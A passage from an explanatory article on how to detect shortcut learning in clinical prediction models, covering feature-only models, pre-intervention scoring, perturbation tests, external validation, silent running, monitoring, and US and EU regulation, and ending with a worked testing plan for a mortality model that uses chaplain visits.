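A developer who suspects that a model is using a group of features as a shortcut can train a second model on those features alone. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues did this with hospital charges, and other researchers have done it with test orders, diagnostic codes and recording dates. The method detects shortcuts spread over many entries, because the second model can combine them. It also takes little computation and doesn't require access to the original model's internals.

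A high score shows that a shortcut is available, but the original model may not use it. Developers can learn more by comparing three models: one with only the suspect features, one with everything else, and one with both. If the model with everything else scores nearly as well as the complete one, the developer can drop the suspect features with little loss in performance. The complete model may still have been using them, as the sepsis preprint showed.

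Another test is to evaluate the original model only among patients who match on the suspect features. If a mortality model ranks patients well overall but no better than chance among those with no chaplain visit, no resuscitation order and no palliative care referral, most of its overall performance comes from those decisions. This test needs plenty of data because few patients in the group may have died.

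All these comparisons depend on identifying the likely shortcut features correctly. If test orders are set apart but test results are left among the other features, a model can still infer from a result that the test was ordered.

### Scoring only the predictions made before clinicians acted

For a warning model, a more direct test is to discard every prediction made after staff had recognised the problem. In the Michigan re-evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, this lowered the AUROC from 0.87 to 0.47, whereas the second version kept an AUROC of 0.80 or more at four health systems. The test requires only the model's past scores and the times of clinicians' actions, not access to the model itself.

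Giving every patient the same chance to reach a high score is difficult, and the Michigan test apparently did not do it. One remedy is to match patients by time. If doctors first act in the fifth hour of one patient's stay, the tester compares that patient's last score before they acted with other patients' scores at the same hour of their stays.

The tester also needs a complete list of the actions that suggest clinicians already suspect the outcome. The orders that the Michigan researchers used are reasonable signs that somebody suspects sepsis, but a test of a mortality model would need others, including resuscitation orders, palliative care referrals and calls to the chaplain. If nobody records a nurse's worry, it has no time stamp, so the test cannot exclude what happened because of it.

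The test excludes patients whose clinicians acted on arrival. The remaining group is smaller and often harder to predict, but it includes the patients a warning could help. The test does not detect hospital marks on X-rays or the treatment paradox, because those shortcuts are present before anyone acts.

### Changing the patient and watching the prediction

In a perturbation test, the tester alters part of a record and checks whether the prediction changes as it should. Several experiments described earlier altered things that should not matter, such as the time of day, the markers on an X-ray or the spacing in a patient's message. Pias and colleagues instead altered records to make patients appear much sicker, then checked whether mortality models predicted a higher risk of death.

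The researchers trained their main models on 21,139 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, of which 13.2% ended in death. The inputs were 17 clinical measurements over 48 hours, without notes. They created 177,507 test cases by taking the records of real survivors with healthy values and changing one or more vital signs to dangerous levels. They also varied the Glasgow Coma Scale, which scores a patient's eye, verbal and motor responses.

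Twelve of these cases came from a method called gradient ascent. It starts with a healthy survivor's record and repeatedly makes the small changes to the measurements that would increase the model's error fastest, gradually producing a patient who deteriorates over the 48 hours. Two doctors reviewed these twelve cases and agreed that all should receive a high predicted risk.

The table shows how often three models predicted high risk when they should have. An LSTM is a recurrent network, and the channel-wise version processes each measurement separately before combining them.

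| Simulated patients | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dangerous vital sign | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several dangerous vital signs | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| Gradual deterioration (12 cases) | 33% | 67% | 33% |

Pias and colleagues report that the models failed to recognise 66% of the injuries. For the twelve deteriorating patients, the average miss rate was 56%.

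Some individual errors are more informative than the averages. When six vital signs were all dangerously high, the logistic regression lowered its predicted risk in every case. It had learned negative weights for 13 of the 17 measurements, including temperature. This kind of model also cannot represent a U-shaped risk, where very low and very high values are both dangerous. The channel-wise LSTM predicted almost no risk of death for 15 combinations of coma scores that indicate severe injury, although the logistic regression handled the coma scores well.

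A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, responded to more of the dangerous values than the LSTM but still missed very slow breathing and very high temperatures. Giving the deaths more weight in training, or adding artificial examples of them, helped little and sometimes made the models worse.

These failures are alarming in a model meant to detect deterioration, but the 66% is not an error rate for real patients. Doctors reviewed only 18 of the 177,507 cases, and the researchers labelled the rest as deaths because the values were outside healthy ranges. Because of the treatment paradox, a low prediction could also correctly estimate a patient's risk under usual care yet fail to warn doctors that the patient needs treatment.

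Some of the simulated patients are also implausible. One combination of coma scores describes a person who never opens their eyes or moves but holds a normal conversation. In other cases, one vital sign is severely abnormal for two days while everything else stays normal. By the researchers' measure of distance, the simulated cases with several abnormal vital signs were almost three times as far from the training data as the ordinary test set. A model may fail on them because its training data contained nothing similar.

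The study shows that a model can score well on ordinary held-out patients without responding properly to vital signs, but it does not establish that the models used shortcuts. One possibility is that they responded to how closely staff were watching the patient. The logistic regression's inputs included the number of times staff had taken each measurement, and Pias and colleagues don't report testing whether it relied on those counts.

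A tester could check whether a model relies on staff attention by changing the vital signs and the signs of staff attention separately. If adding extra measurements with the same normal values raises the predicted risk, the model is using staff attention. As with rankings, the tester should treat related entries as a group.

### Testing at other hospitals

External validation means testing a model on patients from a hospital that supplied none of its training data. The difficulty of moving models between hospitals predates modern machine learning. Lasko and colleagues recount that Homer Warner's 1961 program, the first to calculate the probability of a disease from symptoms, did poorly on data from elsewhere. They also describe a common modern pattern in which a model fails at a second hospital, improves when developers add that hospital's data to the training set, and then may do little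 better than chance at a third.

External validation reveals when a model relies on watermarks, scanner settings or local record-keeping habits, provided these differ at the new hospital. A model that relies on a habit both hospitals share will still pass. For example, asthma will appear to lower the risk of death from pneumonia at any hospital that sends pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care.

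Passing a test at another hospital can be weak evidence that a model is sound. Suppose nine in ten hospitals call chaplains mainly for dying patients. A model that depends on the visit will then pass at a randomly chosen hospital 90% of the time. If a sound model passes 95% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that the model is sound by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. That raises the probability that it is sound from 50% to 51%. Five passes at independently chosen hospitals raise it only to 57%.

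If the tester instead picks a hospital that sends chaplains to everyone, a model with the shortcut has only a 10% chance of passing. One pass there multiplies the odds that the model doesn't use the shortcut by 9.5 and raises the probability to 90%. A pass at one hospital with different habits is therefore much stronger evidence than passes at five similar ones. To choose that hospital, the tester has to know which habits might matter and ask hospitals about them.

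A model can also fail at a new hospital for reasons other than a shortcut. Lasko and colleagues point out that two hospitals may use different codes for the same laboratory test, report results in different units or define the outcome differently. A model can even score higher at a new hospital if more of the patients there are easy to classify. Before interpreting either result, the tester should check that the data mean the same thing at both hospitals and that the patients are comparable.

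### Silent running and monitoring

Before showing predictions to staff, a hospital can run the model on current patients and keep the scores hidden. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* (2020) describes this kind of evaluation on live operational data as crucial for a model that predicts death in hospital, and notes that earlier such models had not been tested this way. A hidden trial catches label leakage especially well, because the model can't use a billing code that nobody has assigned yet. It also exposes delayed or missing data feeds. Since clinicians don't see the scores, the predictions can't become self-fulfilling by influencing treatment.

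But a silent run at the same hospital tests the model under the same staff habits. If staff still call chaplains for the dying, as they did in the training data, the visit will still predict death. The run also has to last long enough to include enough deaths. About 2% of patients admitted to American hospitals die there, so 1,000 admissions would include about 20 deaths. By a standard approximation, a measured AUROC of 0.85 would then have a margin of error of about 0.11. With 10,000 admissions, the margin falls to about 0.03.

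Monitoring has to continue once staff can see the scores, because both habits and patients change. The AUROC alone is a poor way to detect these changes. In the earlier example of routine chaplain visits to a tenth of patients, it fell only slightly even though the model overstated the risk after a visit by a factor of 2.5. Tracking how often each important feature occurs can reveal such a change much sooner, since the hospital doesn't have to wait for outcomes. The hospital also needs to monitor calibration and deaths, though these are harder to interpret after launch because the model affects treatment.

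Records of when staff disagree with a model are also useful. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes a Medicare pilot in which AI systems help decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after human review. Reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. Disagreement records don't show errors that reviewers accept, and such errors are the main danger when automation bias is strong.

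### Who has to run or report these tests

Several rules and guidelines require information that could help expose a shortcut, but none of those below requires a specific test for shortcuts.

TRIPOD+AI is a 2024 checklist of 27 items that researchers should report when they publish a clinical prediction model. They include a definition of every predictor, with how and when researchers measured it. A complete definition would reveal whether a model used billing codes from after discharge. Journals can require the checklist, but it has no legal force, and a company that sells a model without publishing a study does not have to complete it. The checklist covers only reporting, so a study can comply even if researchers never tested the model at another hospital.

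#### United States

Since January 2025, developers of federally certified health record software have had to give users 31 facts, called *source attributes*, about the predictive tools they supply, including the training data, intended patients, known risks, validation results and monitoring plans. They have also had to apply risk management to the tools. In October 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services published the final version of *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule known as HTI-5. According to Nonalgorithmic, the rule removes both requirements from December 28, 2026.

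The final rule removed 14 certification criteria, down from the 34 that the law firm Reed Smith counted in the proposal. It still cut the AI transparency requirements. Officials argued that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that complying discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most public commenters on this cut opposed it, and some said the information's main readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software, not clinicians.

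A doctor on a night shift has no time to study a model's inputs, but a purchasing committee could notice that a sepsis model uses antibiotics as an input and ask for a score from before treatment. Hospitals can demand the same facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, though a small hospital has less bargaining power than a large one.

Medical device law covers only some of these models. Software that analyses medical images generally counts as a device and needs the FDA's permission before sale. A 2016 law exempts some software that uses other patient information to advise clinicians, provided the clinicians can independently review the basis for the recommendations. Many tools inside health record systems therefore do not go through device review.

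The nondiscrimination duty, which the government's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) also mentions, requires organisations that use decision-support tools to make reasonable efforts to find tools with race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. This could uncover some demographic shortcuts, but the list does not include chaplain visits, test orders or makes of scanner.

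#### European Union

The EU AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Providers of such systems will have to examine their data for biases, test accuracy and robustness, keep logs and monitor performance after sale. The Act also requires a design that lets human overseers stay aware of automation bias. For systems that keep learning in use, providers must address feedback loops in which biased outputs become future inputs.

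These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026. The Act originally set them to start in August 2027, and the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone that date by a year. EU device law already requires manufacturers to evaluate clinical evidence and monitor their products after sale. As in the United States, a manufacturer could meet a general duty to test accuracy by testing on held-out data that contains the same shortcut as the training data.

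### Testing a model that uses chaplain visits

Suppose a company offers a hospital like Duke an early-warning model that predicts death from the first 48 hours in intensive care. The model uses every entry in the chart, including chaplain visits. The hospital wants it to find patients whom staff are not yet worried about, and could test it in this order:

1. **Audit the data.** The visit has high utility, and the model can detect it because it is one of the inputs. The hospital asks for the visit's removal, then checks whether a model can still predict it from the remaining entries, such as resuscitation orders and family meetings.
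2. **Rank the features in groups.** The hospital adds up the contributions of all the entries that record end-of-life decisions. Individually, these might rank too low for anyone to notice.
3. **Train a model on those entries alone.** By the rough correction used earlier, the visit on its own would score about 0.70 at 48 hours. The company's model should do clearly better, including among patients who have none of these entries.
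4. **Score the model before staff acted.** The hospital discards predictions made after the first call to a chaplain, resuscitation order or palliative care referral, and compares patients at the same hour of their stay. If the AUROC falls to about 0.5, the model is unsuitable as a warning, however good its original score was.
5. **Alter some records.** Adding a chaplain visit to a stable patient's chart should leave the predicted risk unchanged. A model that relied only on the visit would raise it from 1.2% to 79%. Worsening the patient's blood pressure and breathing without adding a visit should raise the risk.
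6. **Test it where chaplains visit everyone.** A good score there is much stronger evidence than a good score at another hospital with Duke's habits.
7. **Run it silently.** This shows whether entries reach the model in time. If chaplains write up their visits at the end of the day, for example, the live model will often lack a visit that appears in the historical record at the correct hour.
8. **Monitor the visits as well as the deaths.** At Duke's rates, about 160 patients enter intensive care each week and nine or ten see a chaplain. If the hospital begins routine visits to a tenth of the others, the number rises to about 25, which staff could notice within a week.

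The first five steps need only past records and the company's cooperation. If the company refuses to disclose the inputs or retrain the model, the hospital can still do the fourth step using only its own time stamps and the model's past scores.
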